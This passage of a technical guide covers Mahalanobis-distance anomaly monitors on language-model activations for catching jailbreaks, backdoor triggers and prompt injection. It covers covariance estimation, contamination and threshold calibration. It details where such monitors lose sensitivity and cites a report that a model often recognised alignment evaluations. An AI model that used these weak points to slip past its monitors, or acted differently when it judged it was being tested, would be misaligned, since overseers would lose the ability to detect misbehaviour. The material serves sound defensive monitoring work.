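Whitening helps if the variance in the direction of the shift is below λ_rms, the root-mean-square eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, and hurts if it is above. The size of the shift doesn't affect whether whitening helps.

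In an example with 1,000 directions, 10 have variance 100 and 990 have variance 1. The squared variances add up to 100,990, so their root mean square, λ_rms, is about 10. A shift of length 20 in any direction stands out by 0.89 standard deviations in squared Euclidean distance. In squared Mahalanobis distance, which whitens the data, the same shift stands out by 8.9 standard deviations (ten times as much) if it lies in a direction with variance 1, but by only 0.09 (a tenth as much) if it lies in a direction with variance 100.

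The large eigenvalues pull λ_rms up, so most eigenvalues are below it. In the example, the average eigenvalue is only 2. Real spectra usually decline gradually instead of having two levels. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the eigenvalues of activations inside a network's feed-forward blocks as a power law, with the k-th largest proportional to 1/k^α. With α = 1 and 4,096 directions, only the 49 largest eigenvalues exceed λ_rms, but they account for half the variance.

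An anomaly can also cause a shift along several directions at once. Whitening then helps if the average of 1/λ, weighted by each direction's share of the squared shift, exceeds 1/λ_rms. In the two-level example, whitening helps slightly even if 90% of the squared shift lies in the high-variance directions and only 10% in the low-variance ones.

All this favors whitening when the shift is in a random direction, but an anomaly's direction needn't be random. If a model represents some misbehavior as a large shift along a direction that also varies a lot across ordinary inputs, Euclidean distance could be the better score.

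### The price of dimension

Whitening gives every direction equal weight, including the thousands that are unrelated to a particular anomaly and only add noise. Suppose an anomaly shifts the activation by five standard deviations along one direction, which gives it a Mahalanobis length of 5. If the monitor's builder knows that direction, the monitor can measure the activation along it alone, and the anomaly stands out by 5 standard deviations. If the builder knows only that the shift lies somewhere in k dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance over those dimensions rises by 25, against a normal standard deviation of √(2k).

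| Score | Rise, in standard deviations | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Position along the known direction | 5 | 99.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance in 15 dimensions | 4.6 | 79% |
| Mahalanobis distance in 4,096 dimensions | 0.28 | 2% |

The recall figures assume Gaussian activations. In 15 dimensions, recall is lower than a rise of 4.6 standard deviations might suggest, because the squared distance has a long upper tail on normal inputs and varies even more on shifted ones. In 4,096 dimensions, the detector catches 2% of the anomalies while flagging 1% of normal inputs, so it is almost useless against this shift. The shift would need a Mahalanobis length of about 21 to raise the average squared distance by 5 standard deviations there.

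This also explains how Euclidean distance can work better than Mahalanobis distance. In the example with 1,000 directions, nearly all the variation in Euclidean distance comes from the 10 with large variance, so it behaves much like a score computed from those 10 alone. A shift of Mahalanobis length 5 along one of them raises squared Euclidean distance by 5.6 standard deviations, but squared Mahalanobis distance by only 0.56.

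A detector's designer who has a good guess about which directions are relevant can discard the rest. Some jailbreak detectors do this by scoring only a few features connected with refusal. But an anomaly outside the chosen directions doesn't raise the score at all.

High dimension is less of a handicap when an anomaly is spread across many coordinates. If an input shifts each of 4,096 whitened coordinates by half a standard deviation, the expected squared distance rises by 1,024, or about 11 times its standard deviation on normal inputs, even though no single coordinate looks unusual. Full Mahalanobis distance is therefore a reasonable choice for detecting anomalies that disturb much of the network's state, but a poor one for detecting a small, precise change.

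### Where anomalies appear

To apply the eigenvalue test, a builder needs some idea of which directions anomalies change. For image models, there is good evidence that anomalies often change the low-variance directions.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, gave an early explanation of why Lee and colleagues' detector worked so well even though its assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix looked wrong. They used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the anomalies. Nine of the classifier's 512 feature directions held about 70% of the variance. A new classifier restricted to those nine reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. One restricted to the other 503 reached only 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

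For anomaly detection, by contrast, the low-variance directions worked better. Mahalanobis distance over those 503 directions had an AUROC of 0.94, matching the full distance. Over the nine high-variance directions, it had an AUROC of 0.88, and plain Euclidean distance had 0.89. A single Gaussian that ignored the classes did as well as Lee and colleagues' version. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the method works because it uses information the classifier hardly uses.

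Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, reached a similar conclusion with newer models and worked out why it holds. They studied embeddings, which are vectors that summarize a whole image or caption. Most of the encoders were versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. They also tested SigLIP, trained for the same purpose, and DINOv2, trained on images alone. The main dataset was 5,000 captioned everyday photographs from COCO.

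In the largest CLIP model, the top 95 of 768 directions accounted for 66% of the average squared length before whitening and 12% afterwards. Whitening gives every direction equal variance, so 95 directions must account for 95/768 of the total. Across the encoders, the share of the leading directions fell from 66–69% to 9–27%. The whitened length therefore mostly measures how far an input deviates in directions where the encoder normally varies little.

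That measure detected foreign images well. Ahnouch and Elaachak fitted the covariance on one image collection and tried to detect images from five others. With the DINOv2 encoder and the COCO collection, the full Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.974, and the low-variance part alone had 0.973. The leading directions alone had 0.167, far worse than chance, because foreign images deviated less than normal ones in those directions. The low-variance part came within 0.01 of the full score in all four combinations of encoder and image collection tested.

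The score also ranked normal images similarly to the average distance to an image's 20 nearest neighbors, a measure that makes no Gaussian assumption (average rank correlation 0.80). Different encoders largely agreed on which images were unusual, with an average correlation of 0.62. Neither JPEG file size nor scene complexity explained much of the ranking. Ahnouch and Elaachak interpret the score as a measure of how atypical an image's content is.

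These are image and caption embeddings, not chat-model activations. The closest evidence on language models comes from Holmström and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers to tell which of ten languages a sentence was in. At the layers where two directions held 98% of the variance, a classifier using only those two did no better than chance, while one using only the remaining directions was 96–99% accurate. So the low-variance directions of a language model can carry clear information about the input. The drawback for a monitor is that if the trusted set is all in English, a harmless prompt in Turkish would probably get a high Mahalanobis score.

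Even for images, the pattern does not always hold. Janiak and colleagues repeated the detection test while adding directions one at a time, starting from either the highest or the lowest variance. One vision transformer did best with mostly low-variance directions, but some models needed only a few of the highest-variance directions and others needed nearly all directions.

Low-variance directions can also stop being useful for detection. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Training suppressed directions that didn't help to separate the classes, for both normal and foreign images. They proved that a Euclidean nearest-neighbor score then barely responds to differences in those directions. Mahalanobis distance should magnify these differences, but the small constant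 that builders usually add to the variances limits this. For example, if an anomaly shifts the value along a direction with variance 0.0001 by 0.05, that is five standard deviations and should add 25 to the squared distance. With a constant of 0.01, it adds only about 0.25.

Yang and colleagues then changed the training so that the classifier also learned to reproduce information from DINOv2 that was unrelated to the classes. With a standard network, the share of out-of-domain images that Mahalanobis distance missed fell by an average of 11.6 percentage points. The improvement supports their diagnosis that the original features had lost the signal. Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task might cause the same loss, but in Ren and colleagues' test, fine-tuning BERT made plain Mahalanobis distance work much better.

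### Why Gaussian cutoffs fail

In Ahnouch and Elaachak's data, whitened activations were not Gaussian enough to set the detection threshold from a formula. If they were Gaussian, the squared distance would follow the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and a cutoff at its 99th percentile would give a 1% false positive rate. That cutoff flagged 31% of ordinary images and 33% of ordinary captions. A cutoff meant to flag 0.1% flagged 27% and 29%.

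The formula fails because whitened lengths vary far more than they would for Gaussian data. In 768 dimensions, a Gaussian vector has an average length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The average length of the image embeddings was similar, at 27.4, but their standard deviation was 3.9, about six times what the same procedure gave for Gaussian data. The 1% cutoff is a length of about 29.4, which is only half a standard deviation above the image embeddings' average, so a large share of ordinary images exceed it.

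Lengths vary so little for a Gaussian because its deviations along different directions are independent. On a given input, some are larger than usual and others smaller, and over hundreds of directions the differences average out. In the real embeddings, the sizes of the deviations in the low-variance directions rose and fell together. Ahnouch and Elaachak split these directions into two halves and summed the squared deviations in each. For CLIP images, the two sums had a correlation of 0.76, compared with −0.08 for artificial Gaussian data with the same covariance. An unusual image deviates more than normal in most of these directions at once, which makes the score useful for ranking but also causes the formula to fail.

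Uncorrelated coordinates can still rise and fall in size together, and looking at one coordinate at a time does not reveal this. When Ahnouch and Elaachak tested each whitened coordinate for normality in groups of 250 images, 98.7% of the tests passed. The pass rate was 26.4% when they tested all 5,000 images as one group, which makes the test more sensitive.

Dividing each embedding by its length before whitening, as Müller and Hein recommend, did not fix this problem either. The shared factor affects what proportion of an embedding lies in the leading directions rather than the low-variance ones, and normalization leaves that proportion unchanged. The AUROC rose from 0.907 to 0.954 in one of the four combinations and fell from 0.895 to 0.853 in another.

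The remedy is to set the cutoff from the distribution of lengths in trusted data. When Ahnouch and Elaachak did this, a nominal false positive rate of 1% gave actual rates of 1.0% for images and 1.1% for captions. The distribution is easy to estimate because length is a single number, however many dimensions the embedding has. This correction does not improve recall. With DINOv2 and COCO, where the AUROC was 0.974, a threshold at the top 1% of normal images caught only 61% of the foreign ones.

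The extra spread also makes the earlier dimension calculation too optimistic for data like these. By that calculation, a shift of Mahalanobis length 5 in 768 dimensions should stand out by 0.64 standard deviations, but with the spread measured on the CLIP images, it stands out by about 0.12.

A chat model's activations may not have the same factor of six, but this is simple to check. The builder can whiten the activations from trusted prompts that were not used to estimate Σ, then compute the standard deviation of their lengths. For Gaussian data, this standard deviation is about 0.7 in any high dimension. The prompts must be new because the average squared length over the examples used to estimate Σ equals d for any distribution.

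The eigenvalue test doesn't need the Gaussian assumption if the standard deviations of the squared Euclidean distance, s_E, and the squared Mahalanobis distance, s_M, are measured on the same held-out prompts. Whitening helps detect a shift in any direction whose variance is below s_E/s_M, which equals λ_rms in the Gaussian case. If s_M is six times its Gaussian value and s_E is unchanged, the cutoff in the example with 1,000 directions falls from about 10 to 1.7. Whitening would still help in the 990 low-variance directions, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of about 10.

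## Collecting trusted activations and estimating their covariance

The examples so far assumed that the trusted mean μ and covariance Σ were known. A builder has to estimate both from a finite set of prompts, and badly chosen prompts or a bad estimate can cancel any advantage from using the covariance.

### Which examples to trust

Easy questions are the obvious source of trusted data because developers may be unable to check a model's answers reliably on harder ones. For this reason, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which introduced the Alice and Bob models, fitted its detector on easy Alice questions and tested it on hard ones. Johnston and colleagues did the same, taking trusted examples from the easiest quarter of each dataset and test examples from the hardest quarter.

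Easy and hard examples can differ in more than difficulty. In the SciQ dataset, the correct label was "true" for over 99% of the trusted examples and "false" for over 99% of the test examples. On Mistral 7B, the average AUROC across detectors was 0.524 for SciQ, close to chance. But a dataset on city populations had an equally extreme shift and an average of 0.909, so a mismatch does not always lead to poor rankings. AUROC compares hard Alice prompts with hard Bob prompts, and a shift that affects both equally can leave their order intact. A threshold set on the easy prompts would work much less well, since it could flag nearly every hard prompt.

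The size of the problem follows from the formula for the score. Suppose normal activations in deployment have mean μ + m and covariance Σ′. Their average squared Mahalanobis distance is then

trace(Σ⁻¹Σ′) + mᵀΣ⁻¹m

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If deployment matches the trusted set exactly, this equals d. A difference in topic or format raises it most when the shift lies in a direction where the trusted set hardly varies. Min and colleagues found that general instruction prompts did not work as a reference for an email assistant or for questions about code, so they fitted the monitor separately on 80 clean examples from each setting. A very broad trusted set would avoid some false alarms, but the differences between email, code and poetry would then count as normal variance and could hide an anomaly in the same directions.

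Prompts from safety tests are convenient because someone has usually reviewed the model's answers, but the model may recognize the prompts as tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, one pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Activations collected in such tests would carry this recognition into the trusted set, although this is an inference rather than a measured result.

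Suppose that recognizing a test moves the activation by one unit along some direction, that little else varies along it, and that 96% of trusted prompts cause this move. Along this direction, the trusted activations have a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of √(0.96 × 0.04), or about 0.2. An ordinary user's prompt that the model does not take for a test sits at 0, which is 4.9 standard deviations from the mean and adds 24 to the squared distance. Almost all real traffic would therefore look somewhat anomalous for a reason unrelated to misbehavior.

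Logs of real use don't have this problem, but nobody has checked every conversation in them. A reasonable compromise is to fit on screened logs and treat them as possibly contaminated.

### Which layer and token to read

A detector's performance can vary greatly between layers. On modular addition with Llama 3.1 8B, Johnston and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.867 averaged over layers, 0.964 when they combined the layers' scores, and 1.000 at layer 10 alone. Without labeled anomalies, a builder cannot tell which layer is best. Min and colleagues read every layer because the best one for detecting backdoors varied widely between models and attacks. Combining layers loses some sensitivity when one layer holds a clear signal, but it is safer when the anomaly is unknown.

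*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a jailbreak detector, uses known attacks to choose eight layers. It estimates how large a change would push a jailbreak's activation out of the region typical of malicious prompts, and keeps the layers that need the largest change. This is a sensible use of attack examples, but the monitor then depends on new attacks resembling those examples.

A monitor that reads activations only at the last token of the prompt can act before the model answers, but a disguised request may look harmless until the answer begins. Liu and colleagues found that jailbreak activations at the end of the prompt often overlapped with benign ones, then drifted toward the malicious region as the model wrote. The average drift crossed their threshold almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. Their monitor therefore scores each new token,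 smooths the scores over eight tokens, and runs a second check after three high values in a row. Monitoring takes 5.2 milliseconds per token, and the user may already have seen part of a harmful answer by the time the second check runs.

The reference data should come from the same positions that the monitor will score. Liu and colleagues instead fit their two Gaussians to tokens in the instructions, partly because models refuse many malicious requests and so produce few harmful answers to learn from. This is less risky with their contrastive score than with a plain distance. If the two groups share a covariance matrix, a general shift between instruction and answer tokens changes the difference in distances only through the shift's component, after whitening, along the line between the two means.

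Pooling many tokens per prompt makes a trusted set look larger than it is. A hundred tokens from one conversation share a topic and a style, so they contain much less information about normal variation than one token from each of a hundred conversations. The builder should judge the sample size by the number of prompts and keep all tokens from a prompt in either the fitting data or the held-out data.

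### Raw activations, layer differences or a few projections

In a standard language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, which is the raw activation. The raw activation is the simplest thing to record, and it retains what earlier layers added, including the large shared components described above.

Subtracting one layer's activation from the next layer's isolates what the later layer added and cancels any massive activation that stays the same between them. Min and colleagues compared 16 signals on Llama-3-8B, including cosine similarity, vector length and the spread of attention. Layer differences separated triggered prompts from clean ones best, by an average of 2.2 standard deviations. Because the comparison used known attacks, it may slightly overstate how well layer differences perform. If an anomaly enters at layer 5 and later layers carry it along unchanged, it appears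 in only one difference, whereas a monitor on raw activations could still find it at layer 20.

A third option is to reduce each input to a few numbers before estimating the covariance. The detector in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* joins the outputs of one probe per layer into a single vector. For a model with 32 layers, the covariance matrix then has 528 distinct entries, compared with 8.4 million for a raw activation of 4,096 numbers. A modest trusted set is enough to estimate these 528 entries, but the detector can't detect an anomaly that leaves the probes' outputs unchanged.

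Johnston and colleagues tried a reduction meant to capture unusual mechanisms more directly. For each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), they estimated how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if they replaced the head's output with its average. Mahalanobis distance on these estimates had a mean AUROC of 0.827 on Mistral 7B, slightly above the result for raw activations, but only 0.639 on Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.10 below it. They also counted the sparse-autoencoder features that fired on a new input but had never fired on the trusted set. This method needs no covariance matrix, and it reached 0.737 on Llama, almost as good as Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

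On this evidence, raw activations are a reasonable default, and layer differences are worth adding when the monitor reads all layers anyway.

### Why the plain estimate fails

The plain estimate of the covariance from n trusted examples is

Σ̂ = (1/n) Σₖ (xₖ − μ̂)(xₖ − μ̂)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the examples and μ̂ is their average. Each term describes variation along a single direction. The deviations xₖ − μ̂ add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others, and at most n − 1 of them are independent. With 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, Σ̂ has a rank of at most 199. At least 3,897 directions show a variance of exactly zero, the formula for D² divides by zero, and Σ̂ has no inverse. The true variance in those directions is not zero. There are simply too few examples to reveal it.

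One way around this is to ignore the empty directions and use the other 199, as Johnston and colleagues did for their likelihood-ratio score. But if the 200 examples are in general position, each has a squared distance of exactly 199, so the distance does not distinguish typical trusted examples from strange ones. Those 199 directions would also contain only about 5% of the squared length of a shift in a random direction.

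With more examples than dimensions, the inverse exists but may still be inaccurate. If the data are Gaussian with a true variance of 1 in every direction, the estimated eigenvalues of a large covariance matrix range from roughly (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. With twice as many examples as dimensions, that range is about 0.09 to 2.9. The Mahalanobis score would then multiply squared deviations in the direction with the smallest estimated eigenvalue by nearly 12 instead of 1.

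Storage is a smaller obstacle. The builder can process activations in batches and keep only the count, the mean and the matrix S of summed products of deviations. To add a batch with n_b examples, mean μ̂_b and matrix S_b, the update is

S ← S + S_b + (n n_b / (n + n_b)) (μ̂_b − μ̂)(μ̂_b − μ̂)ᵀ

and Σ̂ is S/n at the end. Ferrari and colleagues use this update in their factory inspection system. It is safer than the textbook shortcut of averaging xxᵀ and subtracting μ̂μ̂ᵀ, which takes the difference of two huge numbers when activations have a large mean. The square of the 17,664 found in Qwen3-8B is about 312 million, and standard 32-bit numbers of that size are 32 apart, so a variance of 10 could vanish in the rounding.

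### Ridge terms, shrinkage, truncation and the diagonal

The simplest repair is to add a constant c, called a ridge term, to the variance in every direction, as some of the whitening methods above do. The estimate becomes Σ̂ + cI, and the score becomes

D² = l₁²/(λ̂₁ + c) + … + l_d²/(λ̂_d + c)

with λ̂ᵢ for the estimated variances. When c is tiny, this is close to the unrepaired Mahalanobis distance. When c is much larger than every variance, it ranks inputs as Euclidean distance does. The choice between the two distances is therefore a matter of degree, and c sets the degree. Liu and colleagues use this form after projecting activations to fewer dimensions.

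Setting c too low is a serious mistake when trusted examples are scarce. Suppose the true variance is 0.01 in each of the 3,897 empty directions. With c = 0.0001, those directions add about 390,000 to the anomaly score of a new normal input, but nothing to the scores of the trusted examples used to estimate the covariance. With c = 0.01, they add about 3,897 to the new input's score. A sensible starting value for c is the average squared deviation of held-out trusted prompts per empty direction.

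Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a way to choose the constant automatically in 2004. Their estimate mixes Σ̂ with a multiple of the identity matrix:

Σ_LW = (1 − α)Σ̂ + αvI, where v = trace(Σ̂)/d

Here v is the average variance. The weight α comes from the data:

α = min(1, (1/n²) Σₖ ‖(xₖ − μ̂)(xₖ − μ̂)ᵀ − Σ̂‖² / ‖Σ̂ − vI‖²)

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The numerator estimates the sampling error in Σ̂, and the denominator measures how far Σ̂ is from having equal variance in all directions. Noisy estimates and nearly even variances both lead to more shrinkage. For ranking inputs, the result is identical to a ridge with c = αv/(1 − α).

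Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage suits a monitor built from trusted data because it needs no anomalous examples and no tuning. However, it is designed to minimize the error in the entries of Σ, while detection depends on Σ⁻¹, and these goals can conflict when variances differ greatly between directions. If one of 4,096 directions has a variance of a million and the others have variances of 1 or less, the average v is up to about 245. An α of 1% then adds about 2.5 to every variance. A direction with variance 0.01 should count 100 times as much as one with variance 1, but after shrinkage it counts only 1.4 times as much. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before shrinkage reduces this problem when the extreme variance belongs to single coordinates. Min and colleagues apply Ledoit–Wolf only to their few dozen layer scores, whose covariance can be estimated much more accurately from 200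 examples.

Truncation keeps the k directions with the largest estimated variance and drops the rest. Those variances are the easiest to estimate, and k can be small enough for the available data. But truncation throws away the low-variance directions, which did most of the work in the image experiments. A middle course is to keep the top k directions and treat all the others as having one shared variance w:

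D² = l₁²/λ̂₁ + … + l_k²/λ̂_k + (‖x − μ̂‖² − l₁² − … − l_k²)/w

An input that deviates outside the top directions still gets a high score, and the builder estimates only one extra number. Ferrari and colleagues truncate first, then shrink the covariance of what is left toward a multiple of the identity and optionally set a minimum for the eigenvalues.

The diagonal estimate sets every correlation to zero. It needs 4,096 variances instead of 8.4 million distinct entries, and 200 Gaussian examples are enough to estimate each variance to within about 10%. Dividing by these variances fails only if a coordinate is constant. As described earlier, however, the diagonal estimate misses anomalies that only break correlations. Diop (2026), in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, measured this kind of weakness on artificial data with 50 to 200 strongly correlated coordinates, using anomalies that broke a correlation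 while each coordinate stayed near its normal range. ECOD, a detector that scores coordinates one at a time, had an AUROC of 0.53, while Diop's detector, which uses many directions, had 0.91.

With a few hundred examples of a raw activation, the realistic options are a diagonal covariance estimate or a heavily regularized full one. The full covariance becomes attractive when there are several times as many prompts as dimensions, which means tens of thousands of prompts for a 4,096-dimensional activation.

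### Scores on the fitting data are too low

A detector looks better behaved on the examples that defined it than on new ones, because μ̂ and Σ̂ have adapted to them. For the plain estimate, the average squared distance over the fitting data always equals d, as noted above, because it works out to trace(Σ̂⁻¹Σ̂). For new Gaussian data from the same source, the expected value is larger:

d(n + 1)/(n − d − 2)

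With 5,000 examples in 768 dimensions, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is 768 on the fitting data and about 908 on new normal inputs, which is 18% higher. With twice as many examples as dimensions, the average on new normal inputs is about double the average on the fitting data.

An 18% rise matters because squared distances in 768 dimensions vary little from one Gaussian input to the next. In this example, a threshold that flags 1% of the fitting data would flag about 86% of new normal inputs. AUROC would not reveal this fault if the builder computed it only on new inputs. If the builder used the fitting data as the normal inputs, AUROC would be too high, because the detector could seem to find anomalies when it was only separating new prompts from those used in fitting.

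The cure is to score examples that had no part in the fit. When data are too scarce to set some aside, the builder can leave out one example at a time, refit on the rest and score the one left out. For the plain estimate, this takes no actual refitting. If an example's squared distance in the full fit is D², its leave-one-out value is

n D² / (n − 1 − D²)

For an example with the average D² of 768, this gives about 908 again. With 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, D² equals n − 1 and the result is infinite. This is correct because each example lies partly outside the directions that the other 199 span.

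Regularized estimates have to actually be refitted. Min and colleagues refit the Ledoit–Wolf matrix 200 times, which takes little computation for a matrix of at most 48 by 48. By their description, though, the means and standard deviations of the 4,096 coordinates in each layer still come from all 200 examples. For Gaussian data, that alone makes squared layer scores about 2% lower on the fitting data than on new data. This may partly explain why their monitor flagged 12.5% to 15.7% of clean prompts in the backdoor tests instead of the intended 10%. They attribute the excess to random variation in a small sample, but that should sometimes push the rate below 10%, and the average was above 10% for all four models.

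### Anomalies inside the trusted set

Anomalies in the reference data inflate the variance along their own direction, so a covariance-aware score then discounts exactly the deviation it should detect. Suppose a share ε of the examples are anomalies, all with the same shift, and that their squared distance would be s² under the clean mean and covariance. After fitting on the mixture, it becomes

(1 − ε)² s² / (1 + ε(1 − ε)s²)

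An anomaly's Mahalanobis distance drops from 20 to 8.9 if 1% of the reference data are like it, and to 4.2 if 5% are. If a fraction ε of the data is contaminated in this way, the squared distance cannot exceed (1 − ε)/ε, however extreme the anomaly is. This limit is 99 at 1% contamination. Euclidean distance falls much less, by only 1% at 1% contamination, because it depends on the mean but not the covariance.

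Diop reports a case in which whitening made detection worse. The data were 1,259 bird photographs, 1,244 of sparrows and 15 of pelicans, hummingbirds and other unrelated birds. An image network turned each photograph into 512 numbers, and the detector had to find the 15 without labels. Its AUROC was 0.980 without whitening and 0.882 after whitening with the covariance of the contaminated set. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation, also computed from contaminated data, gave 0.989.

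Diop concludes that whitening suppressed the anomalous directions. The formula supports this: if all 15 birds had shifted the same way, their squared distance along that direction could not exceed 83, which is about 2.6 standard deviations of the squared distance for Gaussian data in 512 dimensions. But the experiment did not test whitening with a covariance estimated from sparrows alone. Whitening gives equal weight to all 512 directions, which were estimated from fewer than three examples per dimension, and this could have lowered the AUROC even without contamination.

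Robust covariance estimation tries to fit the clean majority and ignore the rest. The standard method, the minimum covariance determinant, looks for the subset of examples that forms the tightest cloud:

1. Choose a subset size h, for instance 75% of the examples, and draw a starting subset.
2. Compute the subset's mean and covariance, and the distance of every example from them.
3. Make the h closest examples the new subset, and repeat until it stops changing.
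4. Run this from many starting points and keep the subset whose covariance has the smallest determinant, which means the smallest volume.
5. Scale the covariance up, since the most compact part of the data varies less than all of it.

If the subset size h is 75% of the examples, the estimate can withstand almost 25% contamination. The anomalies no longer inflate the variance because the subset excludes them.

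This method works well in low dimensions and poorly on raw activations. The subset needs more examples than there are dimensions, or the determinant of its covariance is zero whichever examples it contains. With h at half the data, 4,096 dimensions require more than 8,000 prompts for the method to run at all, and several times that for a good estimate. Adding a ridge term to each subset's covariance avoids the zero determinant but again requires choosing c. Reducing the dimension first with principal components is also risky, because the anomalies may already have influenced which components rank highest.

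It takes much less computation to replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median). Along any single direction, these tolerate contamination of nearly half the data. Diop's score combines many directions, and its proven tolerance is only 1/(d + 1) of the data, where d is the number of values in an activation. For 4,096 values, that is about one example in 4,000. The median absolute deviation also needs about 2.7 times as many Gaussian examples as the standard deviation for the same precision, and it can be far too large when the data form separate clusters.

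No robust method can distinguish a rare attack from a rare but harmless kind of prompt. If 3% of the trusted prompts are in Turkish, the tightest subset may exclude them all, and the monitor will then flag users who write in Turkish. The highest-scoring trusted examples are therefore worth reading before they are discarded, which takes about an hour for a set of 200.

Robust estimates also assume that the model processes most of the trusted examples normally. In two of Min and colleagues' 56 backdoor tests, training had gone wrong and the model also produced backdoor-like outputs on clean prompts. Activations on triggered and clean prompts nearly overlapped, and the monitor failed to flag about 77% of triggered prompts.

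## Setting the alarm threshold

After estimating the mean and covariance, the builder has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Gaussian formulas can set this threshold far too low, so the builder should base it on the scores of real trusted prompts.

### Taking the cutoff from held-out scores

The builder divides the trusted prompts at random into three sets, for fitting, calibration and checking, and proceeds as follows:

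1. Estimate the mean and covariance on the fitting set. Settle every other choice, such as the layers and the amount of shrinkage, without looking at the other two sets.
2. Score the n prompts in the calibration set and sort the scores.
3. Multiply the target false positive rate α by n + 1 and round down to get k. The k-th highest score is the cutoff, and the monitor flags anything above it.
4. Run the monitor on the checking set and count the alarms.

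For a 1% target and 999 calibration prompts, k is 10. A new normal prompt from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It scores above the cutoff only if it takes one of the top ten, so the false positive rate is 1%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, even if the detector is badly fitted.

Statisticians call the method conformal calibration. It also gives each input a p-value, an estimate of the share of normal inputs that look at least as anomalous:

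p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Raising an alarm when p ≤ α is equivalent to using the cutoff above. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) points out that the p-value can't fall below 1/(n + 1). With 200 calibration prompts, the lowest usable α is about 0.5%, and an α of 0.1% requires at least 999 prompts.

With only 200 prompts, setting some aside for calibration noticeably shrinks the set used to fit the detector. The builder can instead set the cutoff from the leave-one-out scores described earlier, which use all 200 prompts, and then fit the final detector on the full set. The ranking argument holds only approximately in this case, because the final detector is fitted on one more prompt than the detectors that produced the calibration scores. When computing each score, the builder has to keep the removed prompt out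 of every estimate, including simple means and standard deviations.

### What the conformal guarantee covers

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration prompts together with a new normal prompt doesn't change the joint distribution of their scores. Independent draws from the same traffic are exchangeable, but last month's prompts may not be exchangeable with today's. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) adds that fitting and calibration must use separate data.

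*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) gives a test for exchangeability. On fresh normal data, the p-values must be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about a tenth should be below 0.1 and half below 0.5. An uneven spread is direct evidence that exchangeability has failed. The builder can run this test on the checking set, using every score instead of just the few near the cutoff.

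Even when exchangeability holds, the guaranteed false positive rate is an average over all possible calibration sets. Any particular set gives a cutoff that is somewhat too high or too low. With a target rate of α and n calibration prompts, the standard error of the false positive rate is roughly √(α(1 − α)/n). With 200 prompts, that is 2.1 percentage points for a 10% target and 0.7 points for a 1% target. At the 1% target, the true rate falls between about 0.2% and 2.4% for 90% of calibration sets. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points at that target requires about 10,000 prompts.

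The false-alarm rate is also an average over kinds of prompt. If 2.6% of traffic is in Turkish, a monitor can flag 20% of the Turkish prompts and 0.5% of the rest and still meet a 1% target. A separate cutoff for each language would fix this, but each cutoff needs at least 99 calibration prompts of its own for a 1% target.

### Why one monitor exceeded its target

Min and colleagues calibrated the monitor Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting on 200 examples, aiming to flag 10% of clean prompts. In the backdoor tests it flagged 12.5% to 15.7% of them, which they attribute to the small calibration sample.

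Sampling error could reasonably explain a high rate in any single test, but the overall pattern looks like a bias. The threshold has a standard error of 2.1 points, and measuring the rate on about 200 clean prompts adds a similar error, for a combined 3.0 points, so one result of 15% would be unremarkable. However, 53 of the 56 backdoor tests came out above 10%, and chance alone would put only about half of them there. Those tests probably share many prompts, so they are not independent, but the rates were also too high in the jailbreak tests (13% to 22%) and in all eight prompt-injection tests (13% to 19%), which used emails and questions about code.

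One possible cause is the incomplete refit described earlier, which leaves squared layer scores about 2% lower on the calibration examples than on new Gaussian inputs. Min and colleagues did not measure how this gap affects the false positive rate, so the effect is an inference. Its size depends on how much the layer scores normally vary.

If a layer's 4,096 coordinates are Gaussian and independent, the standard deviation of its squared score is only 2.2% of the mean. New inputs score about 2% too high, which is then about 0.9 standard deviations in every layer. If the 32 layer scores also have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, a nominal 10% false positive rate becomes about 14%, which would account for most of the excess. But if the layer scores vary six times as much, as the lengths of the whitened image embeddings did, the 2% gap adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the false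 positive rate.

The prompt-injection tests are some evidence that this isn't the main cause. Each calibration in those tests used 80 examples, which should widen the gap from 2% to 5%, but the average excess was 5.1 points, compared with about 4.5 in the backdoor tests. The definition of a percentile could contribute a smaller amount. Under a common software default, a new normal score exceeds the 90th percentile of 200 scores 10.4% of the time, and the 90th percentile of 80 scores 11.0% of the time. Combining layers may also contribute, because a version of the monitor that used only one layer averaged 10.7% to 13.9%.

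The incomplete refit is a flaw, but it probably doesn't explain the whole overshoot. Refitting everything for each removed example would show how much it contributes, and would take little computing because the stored layer differences for Llama-3-8B come to about 26 million numbers. Until someone does this, an operator should plan around the measured 15% or so instead of the nominal 10%.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

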